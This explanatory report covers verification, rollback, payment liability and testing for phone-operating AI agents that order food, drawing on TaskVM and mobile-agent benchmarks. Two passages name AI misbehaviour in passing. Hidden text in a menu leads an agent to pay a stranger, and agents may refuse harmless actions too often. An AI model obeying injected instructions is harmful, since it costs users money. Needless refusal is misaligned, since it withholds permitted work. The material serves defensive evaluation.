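In October 2026, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, presented TaskVM, a prototype that combines result checks and recovery for agents that work through screens. Instead of a list of steps, the user sees and edits what should be true at the end. The desired state holds the values the agent should establish, the preserved state holds facts it must not disturb, and the observed state holds what the apps currently show. For the pizza order, this could look as follows:

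| Fact | Desired or preserved | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| New orders from restaurant R | Desired: one, with two margheritas | One, with two margheritas |
| Delivery address | Desired: Home | Office |
| Tomorrow's grocery order | Preserved: unchanged | Unchanged |

The task counts as complete only if

observed ⊨ desired and observed ⊨ preserved

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Here the first condition fails because of the address. The second condition catches side effects that a check of the pizza order alone would miss.

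The executor, the part that operates the apps, can't declare the task complete. A separate verifier checks fresh screenshots without receiving the executor's reasoning. It also needs evidence that the agent made the change, so an order placed last Friday wouldn't count. In the tests, however, both parts used GPT-5.6 Sol and could misread a page in the same way. The verifier can also check only what the app displays. Yang and colleagues note that a booking page showing a new date doesn't prove that the airline has processed the refund.

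If the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM lists the completed actions and marks each one as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. It then taps through the reversals and compensations that the apps allow. It treats a finalised payment as irreversible and locks it, so the user can't mistake the rollback button for a refund.

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents on 36 tasks in simulated apps. All three used the same model.

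| | TaskVM | Agent acting directly | Agent that plans first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that met every condition | 21 | 18 | 17 |
| Average share of conditions met | 87.0% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Earlier states restored on request | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Model calls in total | 1,126 | 1,361 | 1,031 |
| Average time per task | 9.2 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

TaskVM's three extra successes in 36 tasks could be due to chance, and it still failed 15. The other two agents had no function for restoring an earlier state, so their zeros are unsurprising. TaskVM took more than twice as long, though not all of the extra time went into checking. Nine minutes may be fine for rearranging a calendar, but by then it might be too late to cancel a pizza order.

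### What 37 people thought of TaskVM

In a second study, 37 people used both TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise an agent. Yang and colleagues replayed the same recording of the agent's steps and errors in both, so that any difference in opinion would come from the interface.

On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat version. They rated their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with the chat version. Eleven people used TaskVM's rollback function a total of 17 times, while two people reset the chat version a total of four times. Differences in usability and overall workload were not statistically significant.

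Because the agent's work was prerecorded, the study can't show that TaskVM makes fewer mistakes or that its rollback works in a live app. It also can't show that the extra trust is justified. With each interface, participants' own corrections succeeded in 18 of 35 scored attempts at the end of the task. A display that raises trust without improving results could make people less careful with payments.

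Those correction scores are also odd because no participant succeeded with both interfaces. If success with one had no bearing on success with the other, about nine of the 37 should have. The paper attributes the pattern to individual behavior, but that doesn't explain why nobody succeeded with both, so the scores deserve little weight.

Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live agent and reported a low workload. They had already found TaskVM much easier than the chat, and this time they had nothing to compare it with.

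### Cancellations, refunds and chargebacks

Once the restaurant has the order, fixing a mistake depends on other people. The service's cancellation button is usually the cheapest remedy, but it may work for only a minute or two. An agent should therefore check the address and quantity first, while cancelling is still free, and review the receipt in detail later. Cancelling can incur a fee, and if there are two orders the agent may cancel the wrong one, so it should treat cancelling as a commit step and ask the user first.

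EU consumer law lets people withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This helps when an agent orders the wrong shoes, but the right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly and generally doesn't cover taxi rides or hotel rooms booked for a particular date. US federal law has no general right of this kind for online purchases.

If the merchant refuses a refund, a cardholder can ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback, which reverses a payment under the card network's rules. The merchant can contest the chargeback. Chargebacks suit cases where the goods never arrived or the merchant charged twice for one order. They are poorly suited to an agent's duplicate order, because the merchant can show that it received two orders and delivered both.

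### Who pays for the agent's mistake

EU and US payment law both distinguish payments the user authorised from those they didn't. Under Directive (EU) 2015/2366, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A user has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The user can lose up to €50 if a thief used a lost or stolen card, and may bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with their login details.

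The directive also has a rule for charges made through a merchant, such as card payments. Users can request a refund within eight weeks if their authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected. This could help someone who lets an agent shop up to a limit, but it would hardly help if the charge stayed within that limit.

In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. For debit cards and account transfers, which Regulation E covers, the limit can rise to $500 or disappear if the user reports the problem late. But under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is liable for transfers that exceed that person's authority, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The credit card rules likewise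 do not count use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority as unauthorised.

A payment to the wrong person is harder to recover. In the EU, a bank that followed the account number it received isn't liable, although it must make reasonable efforts to get the money back. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer. An agent must never dismiss a mismatch warning by itself. In the US, a transfer that the user ordered to the wrong recipient generally doesn't count as unauthorised.

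These rules predate phone agents, and the table gives their likely effect.

| What happened | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved the order, but it went to the office | Authorised, so the bank owes no refund | Authorised, so the bank owes no refund |
| The user allowed $40, and the agent paid $80 | Unsettled | Probably the user's loss, but unsettled |
| Hidden text made the agent pay a stranger | Unsettled | Unsettled |

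In the second case, an EU bank may have a record of a valid fingerprint or PIN check, even though the user consented to a smaller payment. Under the directive, a record of the payment method's use isn't necessarily enough to prove consent, but a bank could argue that giving an agent a PIN was grossly negligent. In the US, Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent isn't one. If the agent is only the user's tool, the user made the payment, and if the agent's provider is the person with access, the user still bears the loss under the commentary.

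The third case is less clear. US rules protect consumers when someone obtains a card or login details by fraud and uses them. An attacker who uses a hidden instruction obtains neither, because the user's own agent makes the payment.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can conclude a binding contract for its user, such as an order with a restaurant. The act lets people cancel the effects of certain errors they make when dealing with a company's automated system, if that system gave them no chance to correct the error. It doesn't specify whether this covers mistakes made by the person's own software. Most checkout pages also let buyers correct errors, so this right usually wouldn't apply.

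The user could also claim the money from the agent's provider. Google's help page makes users responsible for Gemini's purchases, but consumer law may limit such a term. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a mistaken $37 charge.

In any of these disputes, the user will need to show what they approved and what the agent did. The agent's software should keep the original request, the confirmation as the user saw it, the time of the tap, the order number and the result of every later check. A program, not the model, should write this record as events happen.

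## Testing an agent before it handles money

Most benchmarks give an agent zero both when it gives up on a food order and when it pays the wrong restaurant. An agent that gives up because the margherita pizza has sold out leaves the user to find dinner some other way, while one that pays the wrong restaurant also loses the user $37. These scores therefore aren't enough to decide whether an agent should be allowed to pay.

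### Five rates

A tester needs at least five measurements, and they don't share a denominator:

| Rate | What the tester counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tasks that end with exactly the requested result | All tasks |
| Wrong commits | Tasks in which a wrong order, payment or transfer took effect | All tasks |
| Missed errors | Wrong commit steps that the check let through | All wrong commit steps the agent proposed |
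| False alarms | Correct commit steps that the check flagged | All correct commit steps the agent proposed |
| Questions | Questions to the user, with needed and needless ones apart | All tasks |

A commit is wrong if it has the wrong payee, item, amount or address, or if it duplicates an earlier one. A correct order also counts as a wrong commit if the agent placed it without the required approval.

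Suppose two agents each receive 100 pizza orders:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 80 | 80 |
| No order | 18 | 5 |
| Wrong order | 2 | 15 |

Both agents have a success rate of 80%. At $37 each, agent A's wrong orders cost $74 and agent B's cost $555.

The wrong-commit rate isn't enough by itself either, because an agent can lower it by giving up more often, and an agent that never pays has a rate of zero. The tester should also divide wrong orders by orders placed, which gives 2 in 82 (2.4%) for agent A and 15 in 95 (15.8%) for agent B.

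Some test orders should be impossible to fill correctly, for instance because the dish has sold out, so that the agent succeeds only by stopping or asking the user. Without such orders, an agent that always buys something will seem more reliable than it is. The number of questions also matters, since an agent that asks ten times per order may make few mistakes only because the user is making the decisions.

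### Recent scores

*SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), an early test on commercial apps, evaluated 11 agents. The best completed 64% of the English tasks within a single app, but only 6 of 40 tasks that involved several apps.

Later tests come closer to everyday use. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on physical phones with live commercial apps. *MobileWorld* (Kong and colleagues) uses a reproducible Android environment. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that can combine taps with typed commands and connectors.

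| Benchmark | Tasks | How it judges success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidDaily | 350 in 94 live apps | A model compares the screenshots with written guidelines | 62.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| MobileBench-OL | 1,080 in 80 live Chinese apps | Rules about what appeared on the screen and what the agent tapped | 61.0% on basic tasks (UI-TARS-1.5-7B) |
| MobileWorld | 201, of which 117 use only the screen | Checks in the test environment | 78.6% of the 117 (Midscene) |
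| PhoneHarness Bench | 124 scored tasks | Rules about side effects, such as who received an email | 75.0% (PhoneHarness) |

The tasks differ too much to rank the agents by these scores. Midscene (2026), which makes a tool for automating app screens, reported the newest result, a MobileWorld score for its own tool, run with a Gemini 3 model on 28 July. The score is well above Seed 2.0 Pro's earlier 63.2%, but with 117 tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 85%. The run also left out the 44 tasks that require an agent to involve the user, and those tasks matter most for payments.

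Tasks with more conditions are harder. On AndroidDaily, Gemini 3 Flash completed 69.4% of tasks with one or two conditions and 58.0% of those with three or more. The pizza order has at least five: the restaurant, the dish, the number, the address and the price limit. Newer models would probably score higher. Sui and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so it isn't clear whether an agent that completed a task would do so again.

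One failure shows why testing the model alone isn't enough. An agent had to select a pizza on a page that had none, and it tapped a dish of scrambled eggs with tomatoes. When the researchers showed the same model the same image and asked an ordinary question, it correctly answered that there was no pizza. The instructions and history that turn a model into an agent can apparently make it worse at recognizing what is in an image.

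### Noise and side effects

MobileBench-OL includes a test of how agents cope with disturbances. It repeats the 310 basic tasks, and at each step the test program has a 20% chance of executing the agent's action twice, ignoring it, or showing a loading page or a pop-up. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate fell from 61.0% to 56.8%. It completed about 60% of tasks with each of the first three disturbances but only 41.6% of those with pop-ups.

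When an action ran twice, Wu and colleagues measured whether the agent still completed the task, but not whether the repeated action left a duplicate. A payment test also needs to check that exactly one new order exists.

PhoneHarness Bench uses programs to check directly whether an email went to the right person, a setting has the right value or a calendar entry exists. In its safety tasks, the agent may complete some requests, must get confirmation before acting on others, and must refuse the rest or leave them to the user. The checks also cover actions taken before confirmation, messages to unintended recipients and changes made after a refusal, so a polite refusal isn't enough to pass.

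PhoneHarness pairs a planning model with another that operates the screen. Li and colleagues compared four pairs:

| Planning model | Screen model | Tasks passed | Dangerous actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Seed2.0-Pro | 74.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | AutoGLM-Phone | 68.7% | 80.0% |
| HY3-preview | Seed2.0-Pro | 57.3% | 90.0% |
| HY3-preview | AutoGLM-Phone | 56.5% | 90.0% |

The pairs that completed fewer tasks refused more dangerous actions, so a builder who chose by task success would have picked a less cautious agent. However, the differences are small, as the percentages fit 24 to 27 refusals on the benchmark's 30 safety tasks. Li and colleagues call this part an early test of the method, not a certification. They don't report how often the agents refused harmless actions, so an agent with a high refusal rate could be refusing too much.

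### Who judges the judge

The AndroidDaily scores depend on an automatic judge called GRADE. Each task has a guideline that states what the agent must do, what it must not do and how good its output must be. A vision-language model examines the screenshots one by one, records evidence such as a price that appears on only one page, and then marks the whole run as a pass or a fail.

Sui and colleagues compared GRADE's verdicts with human labels for 879 runs, and the two agreed on 87.37% of them. GRADE passed 86 of the 666 failed runs and rejected 25 of the 213 successful ones. So 31% of the runs it passed had failed. This share would be lower for a stronger agent, because there would be fewer failures to misjudge.

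Such a judge may be good enough for comparing models but not for approving payments. If 10 of 1,000 orders were wrong, a judge with these error rates would pass about one of the wrong orders and reject about 116 correct ones. Having people check the runs doesn't easily solve this. On 100 runs that were hard to judge from the screenshots, five people without special training agreed with the expert labels 56% to 67% of the time, even with the guidelines, while GRADE reached 73%.

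Rules written for each task did better. The rules in MobileBench-OL matched human judgments on 97.5% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's runs and marked only 5 of 524 failed runs as successful. For a payment, the tester should also compare the service's own record of the order with the request.

### Why benchmarks stop before the payment

In *UINavBench*, Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues tested agents on 116 tasks in 36 iPhone apps, including Amazon and Starbucks, and the best agent completed 40%. They excluded every task that requires payment, along with tasks whose effects might be hard to reverse. AndroidDaily's guidelines can forbid a final payment, and a person watches each run and can abort it. In one MobileBench-OL task, the agent fills in a courier order and checks the price but must stay on the page without submitting the order.

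An agent that does well on such tasks can prepare an order, but its score is little evidence of how well it will handle steps 8 to 10 of the pizza order, in which it places the order, waits and reads the receipt.

The researchers have good reasons to stop there. Testing the pizza order 3,000 times would cost $111,000 and produce 6,000 pizzas. Cancelling each order would burden the restaurants, and the delivery service would probably block the account.

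Resetting the accounts is also difficult. Agrawal and colleagues classify changes by where they take effect. An alarm exists only on the phone and disappears when the tester restores the phone. A note in a cloud account stays on a company's server, and other people may notice when an account follows a podcast. Programs have to undo both of these changes through the app, but they can't undo a pizza delivery.

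MobileBench-OL uses an agent to carry out 255 resets after each round of tests, such as emptying a shopping basket. When people checked the resets, they found that about 14 had failed. The tester should therefore check the basket and address before each run to confirm that the reset worked.

Finally, an outside tester can't access a live app's back end, so they can't look up the result of a run in the service's database.

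### Mock apps and live apps

A mock app imitates a real one and runs on the tester's own server, which removes most of these obstacles:

| | Mock app | Live app |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Simulated, so thousands of runs are affordable | Real money |
| Result | The database lists every order | The tester relies on the order history and bank records |
| Starting state | Identical for every run | Prices, suggestions and baskets change |
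| Faults | The tester can lose a reply or raise a fee on purpose | They occur rarely and at random |
| Realism | Only the surprises that someone built in | The screens that customers will see |

*MobiFlow* (2026) tests agents on recorded screens from 20 real apps. The recordings are linked into a graph, so an agent can reach the goal by any of several correct routes. After a wrong action, the screen stays the same, goes blank or shows a hint, so an agent that selects the wrong pizza can't go on to order it. The method is therefore useful for measuring task success but unsuitable for measuring wrong commits, such as placing the wrong order.

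A builder therefore needs a mock app to test the payment and the live app to test the steps before it. A few real payments can then reveal differences between the two apps. If the builder also owns the delivery app, a test version with simulated payments is better than either.

### Twenty steps at 99%

If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and can't be corrected, the chance that the whole order succeeds is

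0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82%. To reach 95%, the agent would need to get 99.74% of its steps right, which allows about one error in 390 steps.

The results from MobileBench-OL roughly follow this pattern. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 61.0% of the basic tasks, which take a person 5.6 steps on average. That corresponds to a 91.6% success rate per step. At that rate, it would be expected to complete 13% of the long tasks, which average 22.7 steps, and it completed 15.0%. The match may be partly luck, since there were only 60 long tasks and they involved different work from the basic tasks.

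If an agent with 99% accuracy per step notices and corrects half of its errors, its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 82% to about 90%. Many of the remaining failures will be cases where the agent never placed the order, so this calculation doesn't estimate how often it makes a wrong payment.

An average can also hide one bad step. Suppose an agent gets each of 19 steps right 99.9% of the time but selects the correct address only 80% of the time. Its average accuracy is 98.9% per step, but only 78% of its orders succeed. Raising the address step to 99.9% would increase the share of successful orders to 98%. The tester should report the error rate of each step so the builder can see which ones to fix.

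### No wrong payment in 300 runs

Suppose an agent has placed 300 test orders without a wrong payment. Its true error rate could still be close to 1%. At exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no error in 300 independent runs would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. In general, the upper limit after n runs without an error is about 3/n. A claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

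Each error the tester observes makes the same claim more expensive:

| Wrong payments observed | Runs needed to claim less than 1% | Runs needed to claim less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance, because after a failure it is tempting to keep adding runs until the results look good again.

The runs also have to resemble real use. If 300 runs consist of 30 different orders repeated ten times, and the agent always handles a given order the same way, the tester has observed only 30 cases. The upper limit on the failure rate is then almost 10%, not 1%. Repeating orders still helps to reveal errors that occur only sometimes, but the test also needs a wide variety of orders.

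A limit of 0.1% may still be too high for a popular service. With 10,000 orders a day, it allows ten wrong payments a day.

### When one screen misleads everyone

Most builders will combine an agent with a check and a confirmation. Suppose 5% of the agent's proposed orders are wrong, the check misses 20% of those, and the user misses half of the rest. The share of wrong orders that go through is

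0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.005

or 0.5%. In 1,000 orders, 50 are wrong, 10 of them pass the check, and the user approves 5.

This calculation assumes that the user is as likely to spot the mistakes the check missed as the ones it caught. That is often doubtful, because a mistake that is hard for a program to detect may be hard for a person too. Suppose the user overlooks all 10 wrong orders that pass the check and 15 of the other 40. The user still misses half of all wrong orders and the check still misses 20%, but 10 wrong orders go through instead of 5. Measuring the check and the user separately can't reveal this difference.

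For example, the checkout page may show only "Home", while the address saved under that label is the user's old flat. The agent selects "Home", the check finds the expected word, and the user sees nothing wrong, because all three rely on the same misleading label. If an app update hides the street address from every customer, the 5% may also rise, and the earlier figures no longer apply.

A better check uses different evidence, such as comparing the full street address with one the user confirmed outside the delivery app.

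The tester should measure the layers together by sending wrong orders through the whole chain and counting those that take effect. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time produces only 50 wrong orders in 1,000 runs, which is enough for only a rough estimate. If 10 of the 50 get through the check, the true share of errors it misses could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The tester will therefore have to create more wrong orders, for example by changing the address just before checkout.

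### Releasing the agent in stages

A release procedure starts with a test set of orders that customers are likely to place. For the pizza agent, the set should cover different restaurants, accounts and phones. It should also include sold-out dishes, leftover baskets, two addresses labelled "Home", late price changes, lost replies and menus with hidden instructions. Grounding benchmarks and attack tests such as GhostEI-Bench, MobileVeto and Phone-Harm can help a builder choose a model or guardrail, but they don't replace tests of the finished agent in the apps it will use. The builder should withhold some of the orders from the developers so that they can't tune the agent to them.

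The agent then moves through stages with gradually higher spending limits. The numbers here are an example for food orders:

| Stage | Spending cap | Test | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock app | No real money | 300 different orders, ten runs each | No wrong commit |
| Live app, up to checkout | No real money | 300 orders on varied accounts | No wrong order passes the check |
| Staff | $40 per order | 300 real orders | No wrong commit |
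| First customers | $40 per order, $100 per week | 3,000 real orders, each with a full confirmation | No wrong commit |
| General release | $100 per order | Continuous monitoring | Wrong commits stay below 0.1% |

The staff orders cost up to $12,000, but the staff can eat the pizzas. The 3,000 real orders are affordable because the first customers pay for food they wanted anyway. Those customers risk getting a wrong order, so the builder should promise to refund any mistake. If the staff stage supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, the builder can expect at most about 30 wrong orders among the 3,000, or $1,200 in refunds if each order reaches the $40 cap.

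After a wrong commit in any of the first four stages, the developers should halt payments, find the cause and add the case to the test set. Once they change the agent, the count of runs restarts from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

Requiring an agent to complete 3,000 orders without a mistake is a strict test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing, while one with a rate of about 0.01% has a 74% chance. A builder who finds this too demanding can allow one or two errors and plan for more runs.

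The builder also needs limits on failures that don't cost money, because otherwise an agent could score as the safest by hardly ever ordering. *MobiFlow* states that real deployments typically require a success rate above 95%. The benchmark scores of 60% to 80% are far below that, although an agent that only orders food in a few supported apps has an easier task. The builder could also allow at most one question per order besides the confirmation, and false alarms on no more than 3% of correct orders.

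After release, a program should compare every new order with what the user approved. Complaints alone will undercount wrong charges, because some users won't notice them or won't bother to report them.

A passed test applies only to the app and model versions the builder tested. Two months after building MobileBench-OL, Wu and colleagues installed the latest versions of the apps and found that agents' scores had shifted by up to 5%. A shift of that size hardly matters for comparing two agents, but a new checkout page could easily push the rate of wrong payments above 0.1%. A new model can change behavior on every page, so the builder should repeat all the test stages with it. If another company hosts the model, the builder should request a fixed version where the company offers one.

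App updates arrive too often for a full test each time. The agent can read an app's version number and leave the payment to the user until the new version has passed a shorter test. But a short test can miss a small change. If an update raises the rate of wrong payments from 0.1% to 0.5%, a test of 300 orders still has a 22% chance of finding no wrong payments. The builder should therefore lower the cap to $40 again after an update and raise it only after enough correct orders.
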